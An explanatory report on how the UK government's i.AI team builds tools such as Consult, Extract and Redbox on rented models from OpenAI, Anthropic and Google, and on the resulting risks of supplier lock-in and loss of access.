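# i.AI's dependence on frontier AI companies' models

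## What i.AI is and how its Consult tool runs on an OpenAI model

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a UK government team that builds AI tools for civil servants, councils and other public services. Its engineers write the software and publish much of the code. Most of the tools also use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, and i.AI has mostly rented these models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This raises questions about whether i.AI could change supplier at a bearable cost, whether its tools would keep running if a company or a foreign government cut them off, and how much influence the companies gain over a government that relies on them.

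The Prime Minister's office, No10, created i.AI in late 2023. The team was first housed in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other government departments. After the July 2024 election, the new government moved it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). There it merged with three other digital bodies to form a new, larger Government Digital Service, according to *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The profile still placed the team within DSIT in August 2026. In early December 2026, the UK government's roadmap for modern digital government listed i.AI under the Government Digital Service and named no department above it.

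In January 2025 ministers announced five i.AI tools, collectively named Humphrey after the senior civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Consult sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. Minute transcribes and summarises meetings, and i.AI piloted it in 22 councils, as the team reports in *Building better frontline services*. Redbox, which i.AI closed in 2025, was a chat assistant for civil servants. Lex searches UK legislation, and Parlex searches the record of Parliament.

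### The layers of a tool

A tool of this kind has four layers, and different organisations control them. For Consult in May 2025 they were as follows.

| Layer | What it was in Consult | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application and prompts | The web app, the analysis code and the written instructions that go to the model | i.AI |
| API (the connection through which one program sends requests to another) | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Microsoft sets the format and the limits on use; i.AI decides what to send |
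| Cloud host | Azure for the model, Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the app and its databases | Microsoft and Amazon, through accounts that the Cabinet Office provides |
| Model | GPT-4o | OpenAI trains it; Microsoft offers it on Azure |

The top layer is substantial. The code repository for *Consult* contains a database application, a user interface, two processing pipelines and the scripts that set up the cloud infrastructure. i.AI can read and change all of this code, but not GPT-4o's trained parameters, which OpenAI does not release.

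### One response on its way through Consult

DSIT's *Consult*, an algorithmic transparency record from May 2025, gives the fullest public account of how the layers work together. Public bodies use these records, a standard form published on GOV.UK, to describe their algorithmic tools. DSIT's example is a consultation on advertising unhealthy food. In an invented response, someone who disagrees with the proposal might write, "People can decide for themselves what to eat, but the labels should be clearer."

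Before Consult analyses a response, it runs a step called question expansion. It sends the model the short consultation question and background on the consultation's aims, and the model returns a longer question that makes sense by itself. Sentiment analysis then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. For topic generation, i.AI's code batches responses that have the same label, and the model extracts a list of themes from each batch. DSIT's examples of themes include "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling".

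Each batch produces its own list of themes, so the lists overlap. Topic condensation merges them into one much shorter list. Topic refinement then rewords the themes so that they no longer imply a stance. A theme about labelling, for example, should name the subject without suggesting that labels are good or bad. In the last step, topic mapping, the model assigns each response whichever of the final themes apply and gives a reason. The invented response would probably receive two themes, while others receive one, several or none.

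All six steps call GPT-4o. Between calls, i.AI's code fills in prompt templates, splits up inputs that are too long, and checks that each answer arrives in a fixed data format. When Consult exceeds the host's limit on the rate of requests, the code waits and tries again, waiting longer after each failure.

i.AI did not fine-tune the model, meaning that it gave GPT-4o no further training on consultation data. It wrote and revised prompts instead. For dependence this cuts both ways. i.AI has no investment locked up in a customised OpenAI model that it would lose by leaving. On the other hand, all of Consult's ability to understand a sentence comes from the rented layer, and without some model in that place the pipeline produces nothing.

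BERTopic, an older alternative, is a free topic-modelling program that converts texts into numbers, clusters the similar ones and describes each cluster by its typical words. A department can run it on its own machines. DSIT reports that i.AI tried it and found the topics hard for users to understand. Users could not easily supply their own list of themes, a response could not easily have more than one label, and there was no simple way to include the context of the question. These defects matter in consultation work, where a single paragraph often makes several points. DSIT lists no other alternative, and its record contains no comparison between GPT-4o and another LLM, whether a rival company's or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The record therefore explains why i.AI wanted an LLM, but not why it chose GPT-4o.

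### "No" to an external supplier

One field on the form asks about external supplier involvement, and DSIT answered "No". Further down, under "Models", it entered GPT-4o on Azure.

Both answers can be correct. "No" is accurate if the supplier question is about whether a contractor built the tool, since i.AI built Consult itself, and DSIT did not hide the model. But after answering "No", DSIT entered "N/A" in the next five fields, which cover the supplier's name, company number and role, the type of procurement, and the terms of the supplier's access to data. A reader would need this information to judge dependence on Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone who surveyed government AI by the supplier field alone would count Consult as a tool with no outside company involved.

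The gap matters most for data. In the field on sensitive attributes, DSIT states that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the consultation data or use it to train future models, because i.AI uses OpenAI endpoints within Azure. This may well be right, but DSIT cites no contract term or technical setting to support it, and the field for data access terms is one of the five marked "N/A". DSIT says that i.AI's applications and databases run in AWS's London data centre, but it gives no location for the Azure service that processes the text.

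In its list of risks, DSIT acknowledges that proprietary models may carry biases from their training data and that their workings are opaque, and it answers both points with human review. It also does not discuss what would happen if the supplier raised its price, withdrew the model or suffered an outage. Officials can name the supplier in such records. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the record for a different government tool, identifies Anthropic as the model's provider.

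### What the tests measured

i.AI ran two evaluations before the record came out. One checked theme generation on synthetic responses, where the team knew the right themes in advance because it had written them in. The other compared Consult with people. Two policy advisers who had worked on a real consultation each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions. A senior adviser, the "supervisor", then gave what she or he considered the correct answers, and i.AI scored both the advisers and the AI against those.

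Consult matched the supervisor about 95% of the time on whether a response was relevant and about 85% on whether it supported the proposal. On themes, its main task, it matched 62% of the time, against 70–73% for the two advisers. DSIT's summary says that one adviser outperformed the AI while the other did about as well, which understates the gap, since both advisers beat it by at least eight percentage points. The result is less bad for Consult than it looks, because the measure gives no credit for a partial match when a response has several themes, and because the two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so "correct" here means one senior official's judgement. Consult took 3 minutes to do work that took people 6 hours, and DSIT puts the cost at one four-hundredth.

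Later evaluations used live consultations and a different measure, the F1 score. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the tool's themes that reviewers accept with the share of the reviewers' themes that the tool found. The first live test covered more than 2,000 responses to the Scottish Government's consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and Consult scored 0.76, according to the UK government's press release *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025). Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. *Insights*, i.AI's collected summaries, puts that share at 64–69% for a call for evidence on the water industry and 73% for the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits. The human benchmark for the benefits consultation was an F1 of 0.71, according to the department's *Government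 Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*, and Consult did at least as well.

These figures are encouraging, but the "unchanged" rates may include some labels that reviewers would not have chosen unprompted. Reviewers saw a suggested answer and, in the benefits consultation, i.AI reports that they spent 19 seconds on each one. The rise from 60% to 73% is also hard to interpret, because the consultations and reviewers differed and i.AI's summaries do not specify which model produced each result.

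That omission matters because an evaluation of this kind applies only to the model and prompts tested. Another model given the same instructions may split themes more finely, or read sarcasm as agreement. Even the record doesn't specify which version of the model Consult uses. Under "model version", DSIT entered "2024-02-01 - API Version", which is the version of the interface used to reach the model. It can't be the version of the model itself, because OpenAI released GPT-4o only in May 2024 and has issued several versions since.

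So if i.AI changes the model, it has to test again, which takes work even where the code needs hardly any changes. The benefits evaluation gives an idea of how much, since 125 reviewers checked more than 85,000 answers, which at 19 seconds each comes to roughly 450 hours. That is a lot for a small team, but little compared with the 75,000 working days a year that the government says it spends analysing consultations. Repeating the test could also take less work than the original. If i.AI keeps the human labels, it can run a new model over the same responses and compare the results, and it would need people mainly to judge newly generated themes. Suppliers also retire old models on their own timetable, so even a customer that stays with OpenAI has to re-test when GPT-4o is retired.

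### Which model Consult uses now

i.AI's 2026 pages on Consult do not name its current model. The best clues come from *ThemeFinder*, the package of code that contains the analysis pipeline and that i.AI has released for anyone to use. In version 0.8.2, on offer in May 2026, the worked example still called GPT-4o on Azure. An unofficial copy of the *ThemeFinder* instructions from June 2026 includes a setting with "EVAL_4_1_SWEDEN" in its name, which suggests that i.AI had been testing GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on servers in Sweden. A variable name is thin evidence, and it says nothing certain about the live service.

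ThemeFinder itself does not require an OpenAI model. It connects to models through LangChain, an open-source library that provides a common interface to many companies' APIs. i.AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and the open-weight Llama and Mistral models as compatible. In the example, choosing the model takes a few lines of code. i.AI deserves credit for designing ThemeFinder so that its code creates little lock-in. However, compatibility means only that the program will run. The list includes no scores for how well each model sorts responses, so a department that wanted to move to Llama would have to test its performance.

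### From pilots to a national service

In *Building better government*, as archived in July 2026, i.AI reported testing Consult on 26 live consultations and saving over half a million pounds. By early December the UK government's roadmap gave 38 consultations across 10 departments and savings of "millions of pounds", but no calculation to explain the increase. Demand exceeds what the team can handle, and in September 2026 i.AI was turning away new consultations and keeping a waiting list, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The government plans to open Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The government runs about 500 consultations a year, so a full rollout would multiply the amount of work that passes through another company's model. In spring 2026 the code repositories for both ThemeFinder and Consult still carried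 a warning against "critical use cases".

Extract has already taken that step. It turns scanned planning documents, such as tree preservation orders and conservation area maps, into digital records. i.AI built it with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) and opened it to every planning authority in England on 4 June 2026, the date given in *Building better planning*. Two weeks later, 50 authorities were using it and it had processed more than 1,000 documents, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026).

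i.AI built its Extract tool with Google's Gemini (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google's *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions* explains that Gemini reads the text, handwriting and map features. The newsletter writer O'Malley gives the fullest outside description in *Here's how the government is using AI to speed up the planning system* (2026). Gemini extracts the text and finds the maps, and Segment Anything, a model from Meta, traces the shapes on them. Gemini then picks out street names, which Extract looks up through Google Maps and Ordnance Survey, and a third model, MatchAnything, lines up the old map with the modern one. The government rents Gemini, but it could run at least one of Extract's models itself, because Meta publishes Segment Anything for download.

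None of this appears in a transparency record. In Digital Land's *A note on the technology*, the project team argued that Extract is exempt because it does not "assist, supplement or automate a decision-making process with public effect". An officer who digitises a tree order is indeed not making a decision, but without a record, Extract, which is on offer to every English planning authority, has less official disclosure about its model than Consult had as a prototype. i.AI's own page on Extract refers only to "frontier multimodal reasoning capabilities".

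i.AI's *Extract evaluation* of May 2026 covers 413 documents and also leaves the models unnamed. The team estimates that about two-thirds of drafts need only minor edits and that Extract cuts the total time for making records by 40–55%, an estimate in which it has low confidence. The ministry's headline comparison, two hours down to two minutes, leaves out the officer's time for checking and correcting. When i.AI ran the whole set three times, 64% of documents came out well every time, 22% came out badly every time, and the remaining 14% varied from run to run. This complicates any change of model. A single run of a new model could look better or worse by chance, so a fair comparison needs several.

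The Extract team has already faced that task. When Google released Gemini 3 and Meta released Segment Anything 3, the developers began testing both and looking for ways to integrate them "as soon as possible", according to Digital Land's *Benchmarking begins*. In that case they wanted the new models for their better performance, and upgrading meant re-testing. The government intends to publish Extract's code before the end of 2026, which would let outsiders check how closely the software is tied to Gemini.

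## Why Redbox closed, and the choice between bought assistants and open models

i.AI designed Redbox, its chat assistant, for almost any work with text, such as summarising a long report or turning rough notes into sentences, whereas Consult and Extract each do one job. Civil servants typed a request, to which they could attach documents, and a language model answered. They had nothing comparable for sensitive work. The Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, and departments had no access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to DSIT's April 2025 transparency record for Redbox. Redbox could take documents marked "Official Sensitive", a marking for material that needs extra care but falls below "Secret".

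An early prototype of Redbox ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*, an account by one of the teams that helped build it. By early 2025 users could choose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and Google's Gemini. i.AI held one large account with the providers so that departments did not each need their own. It kept what DSIT calls "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models, because detailed instructions improved some answers but made others confusing.

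Redbox was therefore barely tied to any one model. If OpenAI had raised its prices, users could have picked Claude from the menu. But Redbox was also easy to replace, because it was a thin wrapper around the models. Most of what users valued came from the models themselves, which the same companies could sell to departments directly.

In February 2025 Redbox had 2,000 users and was gaining about 150 a week. It peaked at 5,330 users, and more than 6,000 people used it in all. They had 150,000 chats, an average of about 25 each over the tool's life, so many of them can't have used it daily.

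i.AI announced the closure in October 2025, in a post listed in *Insights*. Its explanation was that Copilot and Google's Gemini assistant had become widely available in government, and that it wanted to work on projects that help the public more directly. Microsoft had a long head start. Between September and December 2024 the government gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees, according to the UK government's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report*. That was ten times the number of Redbox users the following February, and the experiment ended before ministers had even announced Humphrey.

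Price also counted against Redbox. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that similar tools came with Microsoft packages the government had already bought. A department with one of these packages pays nothing extra for its assistant, but would have to cover the full cost of running Redbox. Suppliers often use bundling to extend their position from one product to the next, and it works even if the new product is no better.

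The evidence that Copilot was better is thin. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran its own Copilot trial and found small time savings on most tasks, but no evidence that these raised productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. i.AI's decision is still easy to defend, because a small public team gains little by maintaining a general chat tool that large companies also sell.

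### What a department gives up with a finished product

Redbox's users already depended on rented models. Moving to Copilot hands over the application layer as well.

| | Redbox | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | i.AI designed it and usually released a new version more than once a week | Microsoft designs it and decides when it changes |
| Model | i.AI chose the menu and users picked from it | Microsoft decides which models are on offer |
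| Price | i.AI paid the providers according to use | The department pays for each user, or gets a basic version with its Microsoft subscription |
| Logs | i.AI kept data in the UK for 30 days | Microsoft stores them in the department's account, under retention settings that the department controls |

The change in pricing matters most for light users. Under pay-per-use pricing, someone who asks two questions a month costs almost nothing, but a full Copilot licence costs the same for that person as for someone who uses it all day. The basic version avoids the licence fee, but the department gets only the features Microsoft chooses to include.

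A team that wants to build a better assistant needs to know which tasks officials give the current one and where it fails, and it can learn this from logs. i.AI did not make full use of Redbox's logs. DSIT states that even administrators could not see the stored data, although it also describes developers checking responses that users had rated. A department can still access Copilot's logs, but only Microsoft can use them to change the product.

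Unlike Redbox, Copilot can search the files and emails that a user already has permission to open. This can expose old mistakes in those permissions, as the UK government warned departments in its trial. It also makes Copilot harder to replace, because a rival assistant would need the same access to the department's Microsoft files, and Microsoft controls the means of connecting to them.

Departments have had little common guidance on such choices. DSIT planned to publish a Digital Sourcing Strategy in March 2026 on when government should build software and when to buy it, but paused the strategy, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the responsible team was busy renegotiating major technology contracts.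 In the same letter he listed Redbox among the pilots DSIT had closed and wrote that several of them were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms".

### The department that kept its Redbox

DBT made the opposite choice. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how DBT took i.AI's published code in 2024 and, with joint workshops and a staff secondment, had its own Redbox running within a month. By February 2025, about 200 staff were in the trial and about 50 used the tool on a given day.

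DBT's version of Redbox used retrieval-augmented generation. It cut each uploaded document into chunks, and an embedding model, Amazon's Titan, converted each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asked a question, the software retrieved the chunks whose numbers were closest to those of the question and sent them to Claude 3 Sonnet, which wrote a reply with citations.

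DBT wrote in a transparency record that it used Claude 3 Sonnet because Sonnet was "currently the best model available via AWS Bedrock". Bedrock is an Amazon service that offers models from several companies. DBT's systems already ran on Amazon's cloud, so Bedrock let it add a model without sending documents to another host. In early 2025, Bedrock offered neither GPT-4o nor Gemini, so limiting the choice to Bedrock excluded both before any comparison of quality.

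The list could be even shorter for a particular customer. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, and DBT links to the announcement in its record. Amazon introduces models region by region, so a department that wants its data processed in London may have to wait for a model that is already available in the United States. That would explain DBT's choice, though the department does not name the region it used. DBT cites Anthropic's published test scores as evidence of the quality of the model it chose, and describes a fuller evaluation framework of its own as a future step.

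A department can avoid being limited to one host's models by opening accounts with several hosts, as i.AI did for Redbox, but each account requires another contract and security review. If DBT stays with Bedrock, it can replace Claude with any other model on the list without changing host. This makes it less dependent on the model company but more dependent on Amazon. Titan increases that dependence because Amazon offers it only on its own cloud. Numbers from different embedding models are not comparable, so if DBT left Amazon, it would have to convert all its stored documents again.

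DBT answered "Yes" in the record's field on external suppliers and named 6point6/Accenture and Hays, the firms that had provided contract developers, but not Amazon or Anthropic. Like the officials who answered "No" for Consult, DBT's officials seem to have taken the question to be about who built the software.

When i.AI retired its code in December 2025, DBT could carry on because it had its own copy and developers. In February 2026 DBT renamed its version DBT Assist. Dennen and Chernbumroong write that the old name had become misleading, since staff expected i.AI's general product while DBT was building tools for specific tasks. Submissions Checker, for example, looks for weak arguments and evidence in papers written for ministers, and InvestLens draws information about companies from internal databases. These tools depend on the department's data and on knowledge of its work, which a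 general assistant lacks, so they give DBT a much better reason to maintain its own software than a chat window would.

DBT kept the software but still depended on its model supplier's timetable. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet from its own service in July 2025, so any tool using that model eventually had to switch to another to keep working.

This limits what the department's trial can show about the current tool. The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which replaced DBT in July 2026, published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), eighteen months after the trial ended. It covers the benefits and problems of Redbox and staff attitudes to AI. DBT's *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) describes the methods planned for the first phase, which were a survey before and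 after people received access and a week-long diary. Both methods rely heavily on users' own estimates of the time they save, and neither can separate the effect of the interface from that of Claude 3 Sonnet.

DBT has continued to build narrow tools. In June 2026 it introduced Ask DBT, which answers staff questions using only the department's intranet. In its trial, it answered 61% of queries immediately, but only a little over 30% of the trial group used it, according to Ingham (2026) in *Whitehall's AI playbook*.

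### Lex and Parlex without a model inside

i.AI found another way to avoid competing with Copilot. Its search tools Lex and Parlex began as applications with a GPT model inside. i.AI now offers Lex as a "data layer", a searchable collection that other programs can query. It holds 1.5 million sections of legislation, reaching back to 1267, and 63,000 court cases. An official connects it to an assistant such as Copilot or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asks a question. The assistant sends a search to Lex, receives the relevant sections and writes the answer itself.

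For Parlex, i.AI has released Parliament MCP, which lets existing assistants search debates. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting assistants to outside data. It is less clear whether the original application has closed. Global Government Forum reported in May 2026 that Murray had named Parlex among the closed pilots, but in July i.AI's website still listed it with more than 700 active users and did not mark it as retired.

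Under the new design, i.AI no longer chooses the model that answers. This benefits the data service, which keeps working if a department changes from Copilot to Claude or to an open-weight model. i.AI also no longer pays for every answer. But officials still need an assistant to use Lex, and in a department that has approved only Copilot, they depend on Microsoft. i.AI also can no longer test the whole service. It can check that a search finds the right section of an Act, but the accuracy of the summary the user gets depends on an assistant that i.AI does not control.

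Even the data layer needs some AI, because Lex searches by meaning, which normally requires an embedding model like the one in DBT's Redbox. If the supplier withdrew that model, i.AI would have to convert the collection again with another. This is a much smaller dependence than renting a chat model, because good embedding models can be downloaded for free and run on modest hardware.

### Running open-weight models

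The government could keep its own copy of an open-weight model on a computer that a department owns or rents. Documents need not leave that computer, which can work without an internet connection. The supplier cannot switch off the copy or replace it with a new version. This would be useful for Consult, since i.AI could evaluate one model and keep using the same one for as long as it chose.

Officials had tried running models themselves before Redbox closed. According to *Insights*, Mohamed Ibrahim, a No10 Innovation Fellow, had built a secure offline assistant called Mimo by September 2024. DBT had a separate project on models it would host itself.

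The largest effort of this kind at i.AI is the Open-Source AI Fellowship. Meta, the company behind the Llama open-weight models, funded it with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. i.AI welcomed seven fellows in February 2026 to demonstrate what open-source AI can do in practice. When ministers announced the scheme in 2025, one example they gave was translation for national security work, where sending text to an outside service may be unacceptable. The grant comes to about $143,000 per fellow, which can pay for people and prototypes but not for a permanent computing service.

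The most awkward part of the scheme is Meta's conflict of interest. Meta stands to gain when public bodies build on Llama, because engineers who learn to use it may keep using it, and a government user is good publicity. The government also regulates Meta, while Meta's money helps to staff a government team. Routing the grant through the Turing Institute puts some distance between Meta and the government but does not remove the conflict.

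As a source of lock-in, the grant worries me less than a rental contract would.

When a department runs Llama on its own machines, Meta receives no fee and sees none of the documents. A well-designed tool can also replace Llama with a rival's model. However, the government's usual term, "open source", overstates the freedom involved, because Meta attaches conditions to Llama's use. Meta is also not obliged to publish its next model.

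Hardware is a more practical obstacle. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres. Engineers can compress it to about 35 gigabytes with some loss of quality, but the strongest open-weight models are several times larger. A live service also needs spare machines and staff to repair faults. If i.AI rents the machines from Amazon, it still depends on a cloud host, though it could move the same model to another.

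Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, and most of the strong open-weight models come from China or the United States. A foreign government cannot disable a downloaded copy, so a model's origin matters little for keeping an existing tool running. Origin matters more for trust, because a model can carry political slants or security flaws that are hard to detect, and for upgrades, because Britain has no say over whether the next version will be open.

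The weaker performance would hurt some tools more than others. Extract has to read old handwriting and maps, where a better model saves officers much correction. Consult sorts short texts in batches and can wait an hour for the result, so it doesn't need the fastest hardware and may not need the strongest model. Its code already works with Llama and Mistral, so the remaining step is to test how much accuracy i.AI would lose by using them.

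Public money could help with the hardware and the supply of models, but little of it is aimed at running services like these. In June 2026 i.AI announced the Open Source AI Builder Pack, which offers computing power, cash, technical support and a contact in government to the best projects from a hackathon DSIT held with the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to *Insights*. These projects could produce components that i.AI adopts. NVIDIA stands to benefit, since departments that run their own models will probably use its chips.

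The government has also set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. This would help i.AI if it led to a British model good enough for its tools, or a domestic host that runs open-weight models around the clock. An investment in a company that designs drugs with AI may be worthwhile, but it would not give Extract an alternative to Gemini. Public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol cannot replace such a host, because they mainly allocate time to research projects, while a planning officer needs a model that is available whenever a document arrives.

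## What two freedom of information requests revealed, and the dispute over reliance

Two freedom of information requests have shown which companies' models run inside the government's AI tools. Such a request obliges a UK public body to release information it holds unless an exemption applies. The first answer, published in June 2025, started an argument over whether the government relies too heavily on large technology companies. The second was published in November 2026, five months after a US government order led to two American models being shut down worldwide. It covered the Cabinet Office, which withheld its plans for what it would do if it lost access to the models it uses.

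### The 2025 disclosure and the pay-as-you-go bill

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against training AI on copyrighted work without consent, made the first request. He runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that have permission for the material they train on. According to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025), the answer showed that Consult, Lex and Parlex used only OpenAI's GPT models, while Redbox used GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. DSIT had already published transparency records for Redbox in April and Consult in May, so the new information was about Lex and Parlex.

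The Guardian also reported that the government had no overarching commercial agreements with these companies. It paid for the models as it used them, through existing cloud contracts. The cloud host bills the department for the amount of text that goes into and comes out of the model. i.AI can stop using a model at any time and owe nothing more for it.

Whitehall sources told the newspaper that analysing the Scottish Government's consultation had cost less than £50, or under 2.5p for each of the more than 2,000 responses. Minute, the transcription tool, cost less than 50p for a one-hour meeting. In testing, it saved officials an hour of writing up, and the minister Lord Vallance gave the same time saving in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). These prices must cover computing alone, because £50 would not cover a day's pay for one of i.AI's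 engineers, let alone the officials who checked the themes.

Even so, the figures weaken one common version of the lock-in argument, that a supplier will raise the price once the customer can't leave. If all of the roughly 500 consultations the government runs each year were the size of the Scottish one, the bill for using the models would be at most £25,000. A tenfold price rise would take it to £250,000, still far less than the cost of the 75,000 working days officials now spend on this work. Some consultations are much larger, so the true bill would be higher, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Officials also told the newspaper that prices per use had been falling across the industry.

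Pay-as-you-go has a drawback that the government did not mention. Because the cloud contract already exists, nobody has to hold a competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before a tool starts using one company's models. More widely, Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) uses data from the procurement firm Sell to State to report that public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without competition since Labour came to power in July 2024. That count covers signed deals, so it probably excludes i.AI's metered use of models. Metered use is also much easier to end than a contract that commits a department to several years of payments.

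### The 2026 disclosure and the withheld plans

Computer Weekly published the second disclosure on 5 November 2026. It showed that ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office relied on models from US companies.

The figure covers one department and is not a rate for i.AI, which left the Cabinet Office in 2024, though i.AI's Minute is among the eleven. As the Guardian reported it, the first disclosure had not covered Minute's model.

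The refusal to release the plans is more important than the count. When a body withholds a document under an exemption, the document normally exists, so the Cabinet Office presumably has material on what it would do without its models. Outsiders cannot tell whether that material is a tested procedure or a paragraph in a risk register.

Public bodies have a respectable argument for secrecy. Section 31(1)(a) of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information whose release would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, and they use it to protect their computer systems. The National Archives cited it in refusing even to name its AI tools, saying that disclosure would prejudice its cyber-security. A continuity plan could be more useful to an attacker than a list of tools, because it may identify the backup system and when staff switch to it.

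That argument applies to the details of a plan, but not to whether one exists. A department could say whether each tool has a second model, whether anyone has tested it, and how long the tool could be out of use before the public noticed. None of this would help an attacker much. Section 31 also requires a body to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the harm, and that interest is strong here because ministers want many more officials to use these tools. Government bodies are also inconsistent about disclosing names. The National Archives treats the name of an AI tool as a security matter, while DSIT published the name of the model inside Consult on GOV.UK.

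### What i.AI can swap and what it can't

In response to the charge of lock-in, the government says that paying by use lets it switch models as better or cheaper ones appear. This is largely true of i.AI's own software, because the team designed both Consult's code and Redbox to work with several companies' models. Switching models on the same cloud requires changing a setting and testing again.

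Prompts and evaluations take more work to move. i.AI wrote Consult's prompts by testing them on GPT-4o and fixing what went wrong, and some of those fixes will work better with GPT-4o than with another model. A good stock of test cases reduces this work. In 2025, Newton-Rex proposed that the government keep public records of Humphrey's mistakes so that it could periodically reconsider using the tools. Those records would also give i.AI a list of hard cases to try on any replacement model.

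Staff habits tie i.AI to a particular model supplier less than they might seem to. The Guardian reported that all officials in England and Wales were to receive training in Humphrey, but staff who learn Consult are learning i.AI's interface, which stays the same when the model behind it changes. Habits create much more dependence with a bought assistant such as Copilot, because the supplier owns the interface as well.

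The cloud host is the hardest part of the system to replace. Replacing it requires new accounts, another security review and often rewritten infrastructure code. i.AI is better placed than most teams because Consult already runs its app on Amazon's cloud and its model on Microsoft's, but this only spreads its dependence over two companies. The wider public sector also depends on large cloud providers. According to The Next Web (2026), 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud providers in 2023/24. Those providers or their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that went to major technology suppliers. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found that Amazon and Microsoft hold entrenched market power, but it accepted voluntary commitments from them instead of imposing binding rules.

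MPs have also mainly criticised this layer. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists lock-in as one of four barriers to digital government and calls the government "worryingly comfortable" with it. Its example suppliers are Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and it does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic in that passage.

Skills can tie a customer to a supplier too. Chad Bond, a director at the digital services firm Zaizi, told Think Digital Partners (2025) that when the government broke up its old outsourcing contracts, it became newly dependent on the large cloud providers and on in-house skills that it never built up. Zaizi has a commercial interest in the subject, but Bond's account is plausible, and i.AI partly addresses the problem. However, the team is small and already has a waiting list for Consult, so moving several tools at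 once would be difficult.

Aleks Turobov's *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (2025) makes a stronger claim about lock-in, arguing that where a government does not control its data and infrastructure, the first supplier it picks becomes the only viable one. This is too strong for Consult but closer to the truth for cloud services, as at DBT, which is restricted to the models on Amazon's service. Turobov proposes a law reserving a rising share of public AI purchases for British-owned firms. This would do little for i.AI unless one of those firms offered a model good enough for i.AI to use in its tools.

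i.AI would also remain subject to the decisions of the US government if it switched between GPT, Claude and Gemini. The Office for National Statistics has noted that the leading providers of large models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American, according to *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026).

### Eighteen days in June

Until 2026, a US cutoff of an ally's access to AI was mostly hypothetical. In October 2025, Turobov warned that export controls, sanctions and cloud providers' terms of use together gave the US government a "kill switch" over European users. Eight months later, the government used export controls in this way.

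On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains in its summary of an article by the lawyer Alan Rozenshtein. It was the first time the US had enforced export controls against a model already in use. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the models a day after the order and said on 26 June that it could restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organisations. It also reports that Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July, eighteen days after the suspension, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access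 to Mythos 5.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. This legal reason was unrelated to any quarrel between the US and its allies, but the order still shut out allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos for cyber-security work. The European Union had received an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Good relations with Washington are therefore weak protection, because an ally can lose access through a decision made for unrelated reasons.

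Such an order works because of how companies supply these models. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep their models on servers in the United States and give customers abroad access to them, but not possession. Moving the servers to London would settle where the data sits and which privacy rules apply there, but an American host would still have to obey an American order. A government can therefore buy "sovereignty" in the sense of data location without getting it in the sense of continued access to the models.

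How well i.AI could cope with losing access depends on what has failed and what fallback it has. The table covers the case where i.AI has already tested each replacement.

| Fallback | One AI company withdraws its model | The cloud host cuts off service | A US order covers all American AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival American model on the same cloud | Works | Fails | Fails |
| A rival American model on a second American cloud | Works | Works | Fails |
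| An open-weight model on the same American cloud | Works | Fails | Works only if the order leaves ordinary cloud computing alone |
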